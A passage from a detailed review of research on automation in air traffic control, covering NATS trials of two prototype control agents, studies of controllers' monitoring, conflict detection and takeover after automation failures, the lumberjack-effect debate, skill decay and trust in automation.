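A trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both agents failed. Hawk was satisfactory in none of the four areas in January and in three in August. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which its aircraft did not leave the sector at the agreed height. The developers then changed Hawk's rules to give exit heights more priority and to detect conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the right height. The August test seems to have used the same three exercises as the January test, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

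Falcon and Hawk failed on safety even though they kept aircraft separated throughout their exercises. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart, and noted six such failures and one unsafe instruction by Hawk. The agents often relied on being able to give another instruction later, which NATS trains controllers not to do.

Both agents would therefore have received a perfect safety score if only losses of separation had been counted. But instructors could see that some solutions left no protection against a pilot responding slowly or a change in the wind. A controller who checked only whether the aircraft would stay 5 miles apart would accept such a solution if a tool recommended it.

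The grades partly reflect how closely an agent follows the methods taught at the college. Hawk scored better than Falcon on controlling because its rules came from experts, whereas Falcon tends to look for the most efficient paths and produces solutions that are less familiar to instructors. An unfamiliar solution can still be good, but a controller would probably need longer to check it.

To find out whether instructors apply the same standard, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 recorded runs. Some of the runs were by human trainees and others by the agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The second figure adds little to the first, because W follows almost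 directly from the average correlation r and the number of instructors m:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

With seven or eight instructors, a correlation of 0.59 gives a W of about 0.64 or 0.65.

Carvell and colleagues call the correlation of 0.59 between instructors strong agreement. It is far higher than when they shuffled the scores at random, and instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. But two instructors could still grade the same run differently, so a difference of one grade between two agents on a single exercise would not mean much. The safety verdict is firmer because the assessor based it on written examples from three exercises.

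Both agents were prototypes and neither was a machine-learning model, so the grades do not show what the strongest AI systems of 2026 could do. The course is also only the first stage of a controller's training. It uses a fictional sector, and the researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

NATS planned a harder test for 2026, Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live data from the control centre at Swanwick and instruct simulated copies of the real aircraft. Researchers would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty, who do not know exactly how strong the wind is or how fast each aircraft will climb.

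## Monitoring and awareness when most tasks are automated

If an agent like Hawk or Falcon ever passed the NATS course and went into service, the controller working with it would spend much of a shift watching. That raises the question of whether people can keep track of traffic they no longer direct.

### Being out of the loop

A controller working by hand looks at the traffic before each instruction to decide what to do, and again afterwards to see whether it worked. When software takes over these actions, the controller has fewer reasons to look and may stop updating their picture of the traffic, which researchers call being out of the loop. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe it as the loss of at least one part of situation awareness (noticing, understanding or predicting).

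Boredom, fatigue and misplaced trust can all contribute to this loss, but they are different problems. People are bored when they cannot find anything satisfying to do and blame their surroundings for it. A bored controller may still know where every aircraft is. A tired controller would probably do worse at manual work too, and needs rest more than a different division of tasks.

Complacency is researchers' term for an operator's misplaced trust in automation. The definitions collected in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* agree that complacent operators check the automation less often than they should, and that this leads to failures. A controller could check every decision the software makes and still be out of the loop, because checking instructions one at a time doesn't require a picture of the whole sector.

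Underload, or having too little work to hold one's attention, is one possible cause of being out of the loop. The National Academies, in *Flight to the Future* (1997), advised researchers to consider the whole range of controllers' workload, although most people think first of overload. During underload, the mind can wander to things unrelated to the task. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that people's minds wander 24 to 60 percent of the time. They also describe a simulator study in which airline pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no interaction with the system.

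### Watching traffic without controlling it

In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) directly compared controlling traffic with watching it. Sixteen working controllers from 12 American centres, fully qualified for an average of nine years, each worked four 30-minute runs in a fictional sector. In two runs they controlled the traffic as usual. In the other two they watched aircraft that stayed apart without their help, while software updated the labels and handed aircraft from sector to sector. A new aircraft arrived about every two minutes in light traffic and about every minute in heavy traffic.

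The researchers phoned the controller six times in each run with a question about the traffic and timed the answer. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half were about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when they were watching heavy traffic as in the other three conditions. Their speed on questions about the future did not differ significantly between conditions. After each run they also had to match aircraft labels to positions on the screen, and they got more right when they had been controlling the traffic than when they had been watching it.

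The controllers had enough time when watching. They rated their workload lower than when they were in control, and in heavy traffic they picked up the phone sooner. They also believed that their awareness was just as good, so they would not have told a supervisor that they had lost track.

The comparison put monitoring at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions for the monitoring runs vague, and the controllers knew that their plans would not be carried out. Controllers who expected to have to step in might have followed the traffic more closely. Willems and Truitt also cite several contrasting studies in which controllers handled paper flight strips less but understood and remembered the traffic at least as well as before, apparently because they had less work. Giving up a task therefore does not always reduce awareness, and the effect may depend on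 the task.

### Eight controllers and four divisions of the work

NASA tested this in March 2015, in the first of three related simulations, and *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller* (Edwards, Homola and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. Eight retired controllers, with about 25 years' experience on average, worked a busy high-altitude sector near Cleveland with about 20 percent more traffic than its real maximum of 18 aircraft. In each one-hour run, traffic built up for 20 minutes, stayed high for 20 and then fell.

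The controllers always had to find conflicts themselves. The researchers varied what else they had to do:

- **Detection only:** software did everything else.
- **Detection and routine tasks:** controllers also accepted arriving aircraft, answered pilots checking in, and handed departing aircraft to the next sector.
- **Detection and decisions:** controllers also decided on requests from pilots and coordinated with neighbouring sectors.
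- **All tasks:** controllers did all of this.

When controllers thought two aircraft were in conflict, they marked the pair with a keyboard command but did not have to resolve the conflict. The researchers timed this from the moment the labels of both aircraft were visible. Every three minutes, the controllers also rated their workload and answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic, such as whether more than three aircraft would leave the sector in the next minute. Quick, correct answers counted as good situation awareness.

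| Controllers' tasks | Workload (standard deviation) | Awareness answers | Time to find a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 3.09 (0.54) | Slow | 340 seconds, the slowest |
| Detection and decisions | 3.39 (0.46) | Slow | Third fastest |
| Detection and routine tasks | 3.46 (0.74) | Fast | 282 seconds, the fastest |
| All tasks | 3.71 (0.76) | Fast | Second fastest |

Workload was lowest with the most automation and highest with the least. All the differences were significant except the one between the two middle conditions.

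Controllers who kept the routine tasks but gave up the decisions detected conflicts significantly faster than controllers in each of the other three conditions, and no other difference in detection time was significant. The experiment therefore shows that controllers with the most automation were slower than this group, but not that they were slower than controllers who did everything themselves.

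The four conditions give six pairwise comparisons on each measure, and the paper does not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If the published p-values are uncorrected, a strict threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008. The difference between 340 and 282 seconds (p < 0.005) would still be significant, but the advantage of routine tasks over all tasks might not be, since it is reported only as p < 0.05.

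Workload alone did not explain the differences in awareness. The two middle conditions had nearly the same workload, yet controllers answered significantly faster when they had routine tasks than when they had decisions to make (p < 0.005). Overall, they answered significantly faster in each of the two conditions with routine tasks than in either condition without them. Accepting an aircraft and later handing it over makes the controller look at it at least twice, which may be enough to keep their awareness of the traffic up to date.

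The questions may also have helped controllers reply quickly. A controller who is about to hand over four aircraft already knows whether more than three will leave in the next minute. If many of the questions were like that one, doing the routine tasks gave controllers some of the answers, and the quick replies are weaker evidence of awareness of the rest of the traffic.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and avoid out-of-the-loop problems. The NASA results only partly fit that idea, because only one of the two intermediate conditions, the one with routine tasks, produced faster detection and quick answers.

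Edwards and colleagues also tested whether workload and awareness had a combined effect on detection time. They split the results at the median into high and low workload, and into fast and slow answers. None of the differences between the four groups was significant, so these results are only trends. With detection only, controllers took longest when workload was low and answers were slow. With routine tasks, they took longest when workload was high and answers were slow. With decisions, they were fastest when workload was low and answers were slow.

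The researchers consider the trends important because some patterns recurred. But the eight people were divided into four groups, averaging two people each, and the direction of the effect changed from one condition to another. In the detection-only condition, the slowest group averaged 324 seconds, but the condition as a whole averaged 340. An overall average cannot be higher than the slowest group's average, so the two calculations must have used different data or weighted them differently.

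### Too little work, or waiting on purpose

Edwards and colleagues offer two explanations for why the controllers were slow to detect conflicts. The first is underload. With little to do, the controllers may have become less engaged, lost track of some of the traffic and so noticed conflicts later. Their slow answers to the awareness questions support this explanation.

A second possible explanation is that the controllers saw the conflicts but chose to wait. Many pairs of aircraft that seem to be converging pass safely, and an early instruction may send an aircraft off its route unnecessarily. Controllers with time to spare often let a situation develop before acting, while busy ones act early to avoid falling behind. Waiting had no drawback in this experiment because the controllers only had to mark the conflict.

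The workload ratings make the first explanation a little harder to accept. The rating of 3.09 is low compared with the other conditions, but it is just above the middle of the five-point scale that Edwards and colleagues describe, which does not suggest that people had nothing to do. A later thesis using the same data describes a six-point scale, on which 3.09 would still be only slightly below the middle.

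That thesis is Claudatos (2018), *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*. Claudatos also co-wrote the 2016 paper and says the thesis reuses part of its data, so the two count as one experiment. The thesis adds runs at current traffic levels and compares automated with manual routine tasks. Its two heavy-traffic conditions appear to be the detection-only and routine-task conditions of the 2016 paper.

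Claudatos measured time differently, as the number of seconds before the loss of separation at which the controller marked the pair of aircraft, so more seconds mean earlier detection. Claudatos also counted the conflicts that controllers missed.

| Traffic | Routine tasks | Average warning | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Automated | 259 seconds | 3% |
| Current | Manual | 247 seconds | 5% |
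| 20 percent higher | Automated | 286 seconds | 4% |
| 20 percent higher | Manual | 304 seconds | 11% |

In heavy traffic, the controllers who seemed fastest in the 2016 paper also missed the most conflicts. They missed about ten of 88, compared with about four of 92 when software did the routine tasks. Claudatos reports no significance test for this difference, and a gap of six conflicts among eight people is weak evidence. The difference in warning time was not significant.

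Missed conflicts help to explain why the two analyses seem to disagree. The 2016 paper timed only the conflicts that controllers found, while Claudatos gave each missed conflict a warning of zero seconds. Dividing Claudatos's average warning by the share of conflicts found removes those zeros and gives roughly 342 seconds with manual routine tasks and 298 with automated ones. The advantage of keeping the routine tasks manual is therefore about 44 seconds for the conflicts that controllers found, but only 18 seconds when missed conflicts are included.

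Missed conflicts could matter more for safety than late detection, because a controller who never notices a conflict cannot act to resolve it. The average warning in both heavy-traffic conditions was close to five minutes, which usually leaves time to change an aircraft's heading or altitude.

Claudatos suggests that controllers may have marked a pair of aircraft when they would normally have given an instruction, rather than when they first noticed the conflict. If they were waiting on purpose, we would expect late marks but few misses. The same pattern appears when comparing traffic levels instead of automation levels. Controllers marked conflicts significantly later with current traffic than with heavy traffic, but missed 4 percent of them instead of 8 percent.

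Underload could still produce this pattern. A conflict was on the screen for several minutes, so a controller whose attention had drifted could notice it late and still mark it in time. Someone with no aircraft to hand over also has more time to search. Claudatos describes an experiment in which automating handovers likewise helped college students detect conflicts. In another simulation Claudatos reviews, controllers who only monitored busy traffic found as many conflicts as those in active control, but took much longer.

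### How to tell the explanations apart

Some of the necessary data may already exist. The controllers had one command to say that a pair was in conflict and another to say that they were unsure and would monitor it. A controller who was waiting on purpose should have used the monitoring command early and the conflict command later, while one who had not noticed the pair should have used neither until late. Claudatos counted whichever command came first, so the thesis does not show how long controllers waited between the two. The test would also work only if controllers used the commands as instructed, which Claudatos doubts.

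Eye-tracking would show more directly whether a controller chose to delay. The delay was probably a choice if the controller looked back and forth between two converging aircraft for three minutes before marking them, but not if the controller had not looked at both. Navia and colleagues tested whether eye-tracking can reveal the causes of errors in conflict detection, though their participants were novices.

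Eye measurements might also distinguish a lack of engagement from the gradual loss of vigilance that comes with time on a task. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers, aged 24 to 31 and not controllers, supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to judge each significant change the autopilot made, and waited between 8 and 92 seconds for the next one. The researchers used longer waits to induce disengagement, and the volunteers responded more slowly after them. The volunteers looked around less both after long waits and later in the session, but other measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, distinguished disengagement from reduced vigilance.

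Eye movements have limits as evidence. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, controllers answered more slowly when they stopped controlling traffic, but the number and length of their glances did not change. Only the order in which they looked at things changed.

Researchers could also run a new experiment in which half the controllers mark a pair of aircraft as soon as they suspect a conflict, and the other half mark it when they would normally act. If the delay with high automation disappeared in the first group, the controllers were mostly choosing to wait, but if it remained, they were noticing conflicts later.

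### Resolving a conflict that the software found

In the NASA experiment, the controllers searched for conflicts but never resolved them. In NASA's second simulation, in May 2015, software found conflicts and controllers had to resolve them. The participants were again eight retired controllers, with an average of 24.9 years' experience. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) compared conflicts that controllers had found themselves with conflicts that the software gave them.

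The researchers hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict, so that controllers could not find it first. The aircraft then appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted. The screen went blank again once the software no longer detected a conflict. In the other condition, the controllers watched the traffic throughout and pressed a key when they found a conflict.

Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds for 59 percent of the conflicts they found themselves and 49 percent of those the software found. The gap was similar with current traffic (56 and 46 percent) and a little wider with heavier traffic (64 and 51 percent). Mercer and colleagues concluded that finding a conflict helps a controller resolve it quickly.

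That result did not hold when Mercer, Gabets and colleagues (2017), in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, used only the 60-minute runs from the same simulation. The first analysis had combined 20-minute and 60-minute runs. With only the longer runs, the proportions became 53 and 51 percent. Controllers now took longer on average to issue an instruction for conflicts they had found themselves (68 seconds against 45), although this difference was not significant (p = 0.088). The researchers suggest that controllers may have been more engaged and less tired in the short runs.

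Response time was a poor measure. Controllers may sometimes have forgotten to press the key as soon as they found a conflict, which would have made their response look faster than it was. When the blank screen came back on, its labels could overlap, and a controller might have to tidy them before doing anything else. Some controllers waited for an aircraft to enter their sector because they needed the neighbouring controller's permission to turn it any earlier.

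The difference was clearer in how controllers resolved conflicts than in their speed. When the software found a conflict, they tended to act soon after the traffic appeared, an approach Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix", and rarely waited until the last 200 seconds before the loss of separation. They often waited that long when they had found the conflict themselves, and screen recordings showed them fitting the instruction into a larger plan for the sector. This is direct evidence that experienced controllers delay on purpose, and it makes deliberate delay a more plausible explanation for the slow marks in the first simulation.

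The blank screen probably encouraged controllers to resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's height, which was simpler because it needed no second instruction. If they turned an aircraft instead, the traffic disappeared from the screen as soon as the conflict was resolved, and they could no longer see when to turn the aircraft back. They could switch the display on by hand, but some found this cumbersome.

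In the 60-minute runs, controllers rated their workload much lower when the software found the conflicts. On a six-point scale, they rated it 1.69 instead of 2.48 with current traffic and 2.11 instead of 3.12 with heavier traffic. The lower ratings are much closer to underload than the 3.09 in the first simulation. The controllers still answered about as many awareness questions correctly, between 70 and 78 percent in every condition. They took 7.1 seconds to answer instead of 6.1, a statistically significant difference that Mercer and colleagues consider too small to matter much.

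The questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have got about half of them right, which limited how well the scores could reveal a loss of awareness. The researchers also never intended the blank screen as a real design. A controller with an ordinary conflict detector can still see the traffic between alerts and start planning before the next one.

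## Taking over when automation fails

When the software in NASA's second simulation found a conflict, the controllers knew they had something to resolve. If the automation itself is at fault, the operator may not know there is a problem. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote that automation leaves people two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Taking over depends on monitoring, but an operator who monitors well may still get other parts of the takeover wrong.

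### The steps of a takeover

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Gouraud and colleagues cite laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. An operator may be looking at another part of the screen, or may see the fault and mistake it for normal behaviour.

The operator then has to work out what has failed and how far the fault extends. If software has left one conflict unresolved, the controller needs to know whether the conflicts that the software marked as resolved are safe. Pilots and operating-room staff have often experienced what researchers call automation surprises, in which a system behaves in a way its user doesn't expect. Gouraud and colleagues link several fatal crashes to problems in how flight crews and their automation interacted.

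The operator then decides what to do, including how much of the work to take back. A controller could turn one aircraft and leave the software running, which is quick but risky if the fault also affects other aircraft. Switching the software off removes that risk, but the controller then has to handle all the traffic at once, possibly with no plan for most of it.

Even a good decision can fail when it is carried out, because the controller has to call the pilot, hear the instruction read back and wait for the aircraft to turn. Some systems are also hard to switch off. At Liverpool Street, signallers rarely used the official switch for Automatic Route Setting (ARS) and instead used reminders to block ARS.

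Noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting must all fit in the time available. Suppose two aircraft will come too close in 120 seconds, and the controller takes 60 seconds to notice, 20 to understand and 15 to decide. That leaves 25 seconds for the radio call and the turn. If the controller took 30 seconds longer to notice, even a good decision would come too late.

### Three kinds of failure

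In an outright failure, the automation stops and everyone can see that it has. The *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, lists several such failures. In August 2024, Brașov airport in Romania lost the video link to its remote tower controllers, and flights stopped until the next morning. In August 2023, software at NATS shut down. Staff had to process flight plans by hand and could handle far fewer, and airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights.

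In both cases, people coped by cutting traffic to what they could handle. This is a sensible way to take over, and it means the operator does not have to match the machine's capacity. It works less well for aircraft already in the sector, which cannot stop and wait.

A silent error is harder to notice, because the automation keeps running and looks normal. For example, a conflict detector can miss a pair of aircraft, or ARS can send a train the wrong way because a planner entered a wrong code. Some of these errors recur, so experienced signallers learn to expect them. Macnamara (2026) points out that older automated systems follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, whereas AI systems adapt to new inputs. If so, operators may find it harder to learn where an AI system goes wrong.

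Situations can also arise that the automation's designers did not allow for. ARS, for instance, keeps sending trains to a closed platform, as its rules require. Signallers often notice such problems easily, since someone usually tells them about the closure. They have more difficulty understanding the software well enough to predict what it will do next.

An unforeseen situation can make automation fail outright. The NATS shutdown began with a flight plan that contained two places far apart with the same identifying code. The software could not handle this and stopped.

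These all differ from a fault in the thing being controlled, such as an engine failure or a broken set of points. During such a fault, the automation may be working perfectly and may even help. This difference matters in the dispute over whether more automation makes failures worse.

### French controllers with faulty tools

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with silent errors at the French university ENAC. Twenty professional controllers with an average age of 28 took part, but technical problems spoiled the data of three. The paper does not give the controllers' years of experience.

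Each controller worked a single 24-minute session in a busy en-route sector, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time. The tools changed every eight minutes, in the same order for everyone.

| Phase | Tools |
|---|---|
| High automation | A conflict solver that slightly changed aircraft speeds, a list of coming conflicts, extra warnings, and text messages to 60 percent of the aircraft |
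| Ordinary tools | Roughly what controllers use at work today |
| High automation with malfunctions | The same tools as in the first phase, but with errors in conflict solving and detection |

During the malfunctions, the solver marked some aircraft as being dealt with but did nothing about their conflicts. A controller who trusted the mark would have left two aircraft heading for each other. The conflict detector also displayed conflicts that made no sense.

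Performance did not differ significantly between the three phases. An expert observer scored each phase from 1 to 5 for safety, efficiency and strategy (p = 0.1), and the controllers scored themselves every minute in a pop-up window (p = 0.52). The researchers call the controllers' score ISA, the name of the workload scale described earlier, but the question was whether controllers were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic, so the experiment has no workload ratings. They did calculate a workload measure from brain activity but report only a combined measure for each phase, which did not differ significantly either.

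They also combined the scores into a performance index:

index = (expert's score ÷ controller's own score) × (1 ÷ time taken to answer the pop-up)

The index was slightly lower with ordinary tools than in the other two phases, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The index is an odd measure of how well someone controls traffic. If the expert gives two controllers a 4 and both answer equally quickly, the one who gives themselves a 2 gets twice the index of the one who gives themselves a 4. A controller who delays answering the pop-up to turn an aircraft out of danger also gets a lower index.

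More importantly, the published results do not include how many of the unsolved conflicts the controllers caught, or how soon. Borghini and colleagues suggest that performance held steady because controllers always try to do their best. That fits the earlier evidence that controllers work harder to maintain their performance. But the measure could also have been too crude to detect a problem, since an average over eight minutes can easily hide half a minute of poor performance.

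The order of the phases also made the takeover easier. The malfunctions always came after eight minutes with ordinary tools, during which the controllers solved every conflict themselves. A harder test would have introduced the malfunctions after a long, quiet period of reliable automation.

The rest of the paper is a new analysis of the brain recordings. The recordings may be several years old, since the ethics approval number dates from 2017. The researchers estimated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from each second of brain activity. They then calculated how well each measure's recent history predicted the others, and combined the strength and organisation of these links into a single number. That number averaged 0.11 when the controllers' performance index was at its best and 0.07 at its worst (p = 0.009).

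This is limited evidence about malfunctions, because only 16 percent of the worst moments came in the malfunction phase, compared with 42 percent in each of the other two phases. Some of the links also result from how workload was calculated, which was by dividing the effort measure by another brain signal. Borghini and colleagues call the work exploratory and warn that choosing extreme moments for comparison can exaggerate a difference.

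### Students who had to catch what the automation missed

A larger experiment measured the response to each error directly, but with novices. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. After about an hour of training and manual practice, the students worked three 30-minute scenarios with a median of eight aircraft on the screen.

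Half of the students had lower automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would conflict and others would narrowly miss, so the student still had to judge each one. The other half had higher automation, which resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve without any warning.

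Students with higher automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the 5-mile separation minimum. But the two groups resolved similar proportions of the missed conflicts (p = 0.14). The delay may be because students with lower automation were judging pairs of aircraft all the time, while the others could leave that to the software. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, so they could not check this.

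The task mainly tested students' ability to notice conflicts. To resolve one, a student only had to select the two aircraft, and the simulator made one of them climb. A working controller would also have to choose a solution that did not cause another conflict, and then get the pilot to carry it out. In real work, the delay might be longer because of these extra steps, or shorter because professionals are better at spotting conflicts.

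### How workload, fatigue and trust affected the students

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues averaged the last two ratings before each missed conflict and compared the result with that student's average over the whole experiment. They also compared each student's average with everyone else's.

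For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For each point that fatigue rose above it, the student was 1.40 times less likely to do so. Students who were generally more tired than others were also 1.13 times less likely to resolve one for each point of difference. A one-point rise in trust made students 1.36 times more likely to resolve one. None of the three measures predicted how quickly students responded when the two groups were analysed together.

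The researchers used logistic regression, so "1.75 times less likely" means that the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are divided by 1.75. The chance itself falls by less than the phrase suggests. If a student normally has an 80 percent chance of resolving a missed conflict, the odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Dividing by 1.75 gives odds of 2.29, which is a chance of 2.29 ÷ 3.29, or about 70 percent. The table applies the same calculation to each result.

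| Change of one point | Chance of resolving the conflict, starting from 80% |
|---|---|
| Workload above own average | 70% |
| Fatigue above own average | 74% |
| Average fatigue above other students' | 78% |
| Trust above own average | 84% |

These effects cannot be added together, because Griffiths and colleagues analysed each rating separately and students who reported more work also tended to report more fatigue. The experiment also does not show that a high workload caused the failures. Students gave the ratings before they missed the conflicts, so the ratings cannot have been a reaction to the misses, but complicated traffic might have both raised the ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot.

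Even among the students with higher automation, those who felt busier than usual did worse. This goes against the idea that people fail to take over mainly because they have too little to do. Underload could still affect professionals, because these students also had to accept aircraft and hand them over, and they worked for 30 minutes rather than watching for a whole shift.

The study was partly meant to repeat an experiment that Griffiths and colleagues published in 2022, using the same higher automation and another 102 students. It largely failed to reproduce the earlier results. In 2022, students responded more slowly when their trust rose, by 9.79 seconds per point among those with high trust, and workload had no effect. In 2025, workload affected response times in the higher-automation group, but trust did not. The researchers hope that systems could one day use such ratings to adjust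 how much help they give an operator. A control room could not yet rely on the ratings, because the results differed between the two experiments and there are no data from experts.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The students' slower responses fit the lumberjack effect, a well-known prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

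The main support comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, which statistically combined the results of 18 earlier experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it took over more of a function, or if it took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

They could not average the effect sizes because few of the experiments had reported them. Instead, they ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and ranked the results by which differences were significant. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation that runs from −1, where the result fell with every step up in automation, to 1, where it rose with every step.

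| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload ratings | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation in normal running is much better established than the harm after a failure. Sixteen experiments measured performance in normal running. Only nine measured it after a failure, and in five of those it got worse with more automation. Onnasch and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they made the prediction beforehand, but a two-sided test would raise the p-value for performance after a failure from 0.03 to 0.06.

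The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but the individual results suggest that only two experiments contributed to this figure.

#### The evidence from nuclear plant operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of those four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with en-route controllers measured performance after a failure, and its correlation was zero on every measure. That result is hard to reconcile with their finding that controllers missed a particular conflict more often with an inaccurate aid than without one. Whether or not the zero is correct, the meta-analysis contains very little evidence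 about how professionals perform after automation fails.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews followed operating procedures with different amounts of computer help. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the theory's prediction. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as predicted.

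Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, covered more of this research, including an earlier procedure experiment in which automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but did not significantly affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. One slide describes the participants as licensed operators, but according to another, most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the computer system.

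The talk also covers a 2009 study in which automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers searched the results for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop and picked out 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

#### The reply

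Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accept that the meta-analysis had few real operators, but argue that the 2020 experiment could not test the theory. Their strongest argument is that a valve in the plant failed to close, while the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The theory is about what happens when that kind of help stops or is wrong. More help from a working system might well make a plant fault easier to manage.

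They have four other objections:

- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The awareness test asked which plant measurements were important, not what their values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.
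- The operators' own ratings suggested more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the theory predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. This is reasonable for judging whether the plant was safe, but the same crews never had to cope with a faulty aid. The objection about routine performance does not apply to their earlier experiment, though its participants make it weak evidence about licensed operators.

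Wickens and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the effect holds in complex real work, and the air traffic evidence does not settle the question. The students with higher automation were slower but missed no more conflicts than those with less. The French controllers dealt with faulty tools, which tests automation failure more closely than a stuck valve does, but the experiment's measures could not show how well they caught the errors. More automation may therefore make takeover worse, but this is not established for every increase, so designers need to test each system using faults in the automation itself.

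### Has automation worn away manual skill?

Operators can be slow to take over even when they have lost no skill. The students in the Australian experiment had learned to find conflicts that same day, and a few half-hour scenarios were too short for them to forget how. Their responses probably depended on what they were attending to. Operators lose skill over months or years without practice, and could then be unable to resolve a problem even if they noticed it at once.

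IFATCA, which represents air traffic controllers, warns that they may become worse at resolving conflicts by hand and making decisions under pressure as AI takes over more of their work. It calls this proficiency decay, the European aviation safety agency's term for skills and knowledge deteriorating without recent practice. IFATCA recommends simulator training and manual exercises to prevent it.

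The federation offers no measurements of such a decline, and its concern is more a forecast about future automation than a report of what has already happened. Its paper argues against licensing controllers for a particular computer system instead of a particular area of airspace, and the risk to skills supports that position. The concern is still worth taking seriously, because controllers know which skills they use less than they used to.

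Researchers sometimes write as if the decline in skill were established. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) list de-skilling, inattention and loss of awareness among the problems known to affect people who supervise automation, but their system measures vigilance and attention, not skill. Onnasch and colleagues also mention a potential loss of manual skills in their conclusions, although they did not measure skill over time.

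To measure a decline in manual skill, researchers would need to test how well the same operators work manually before they start using the automation and again after months of using it. They would also need a comparison group that kept working manually, because skills can change for other reasons, such as age or a new timetable.

The Liverpool Street experiment shows why a single test is not enough. Its signallers used ARS every day and scored about ten points lower when they worked by hand. Lost practice and the extra time that manual route setting takes could each explain some of that gap. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because nobody had recorded how well these signallers managed Stratford by hand before they used ARS.

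## Why operators follow, reject or constrain automation

How much manual practice operators get depends partly on how much work they leave to the automation. How much they leave to it varies widely, even among experienced operators at the same workstation. Researchers have mostly tried to explain this variation by trust, but trust only partly predicts how an operator uses automation.

### Trust, acceptance and reliance

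Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See describe as a belief that a technology will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain and complex situation. Their definition appears in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on power-grid control. Trust depends partly on a person's general tendency to trust machines, partly on the circumstances, and partly on experience with the particular system.

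Acceptance is an operator's decision to use a tool at all, or to agree to one piece of its advice. Most air traffic experiments count the second kind. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do something, or acting on its output, instead of doing or checking the work personally.

An operator may distrust a tool and still use it, because it takes over dull work and its mistakes are easy to correct. Another may think a tool's advice is good but be too busy to follow it. Controllers sometimes accept advice they disagree with, perhaps because it is safe and they have other aircraft to deal with.

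Operators can trust automation too much. Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, which may change with the situation. A signaller with well-calibrated trust in Automatic Route Setting (ARS) might let it set routes on a normal evening but block it when a platform closes.

### Watching signallers work with ARS

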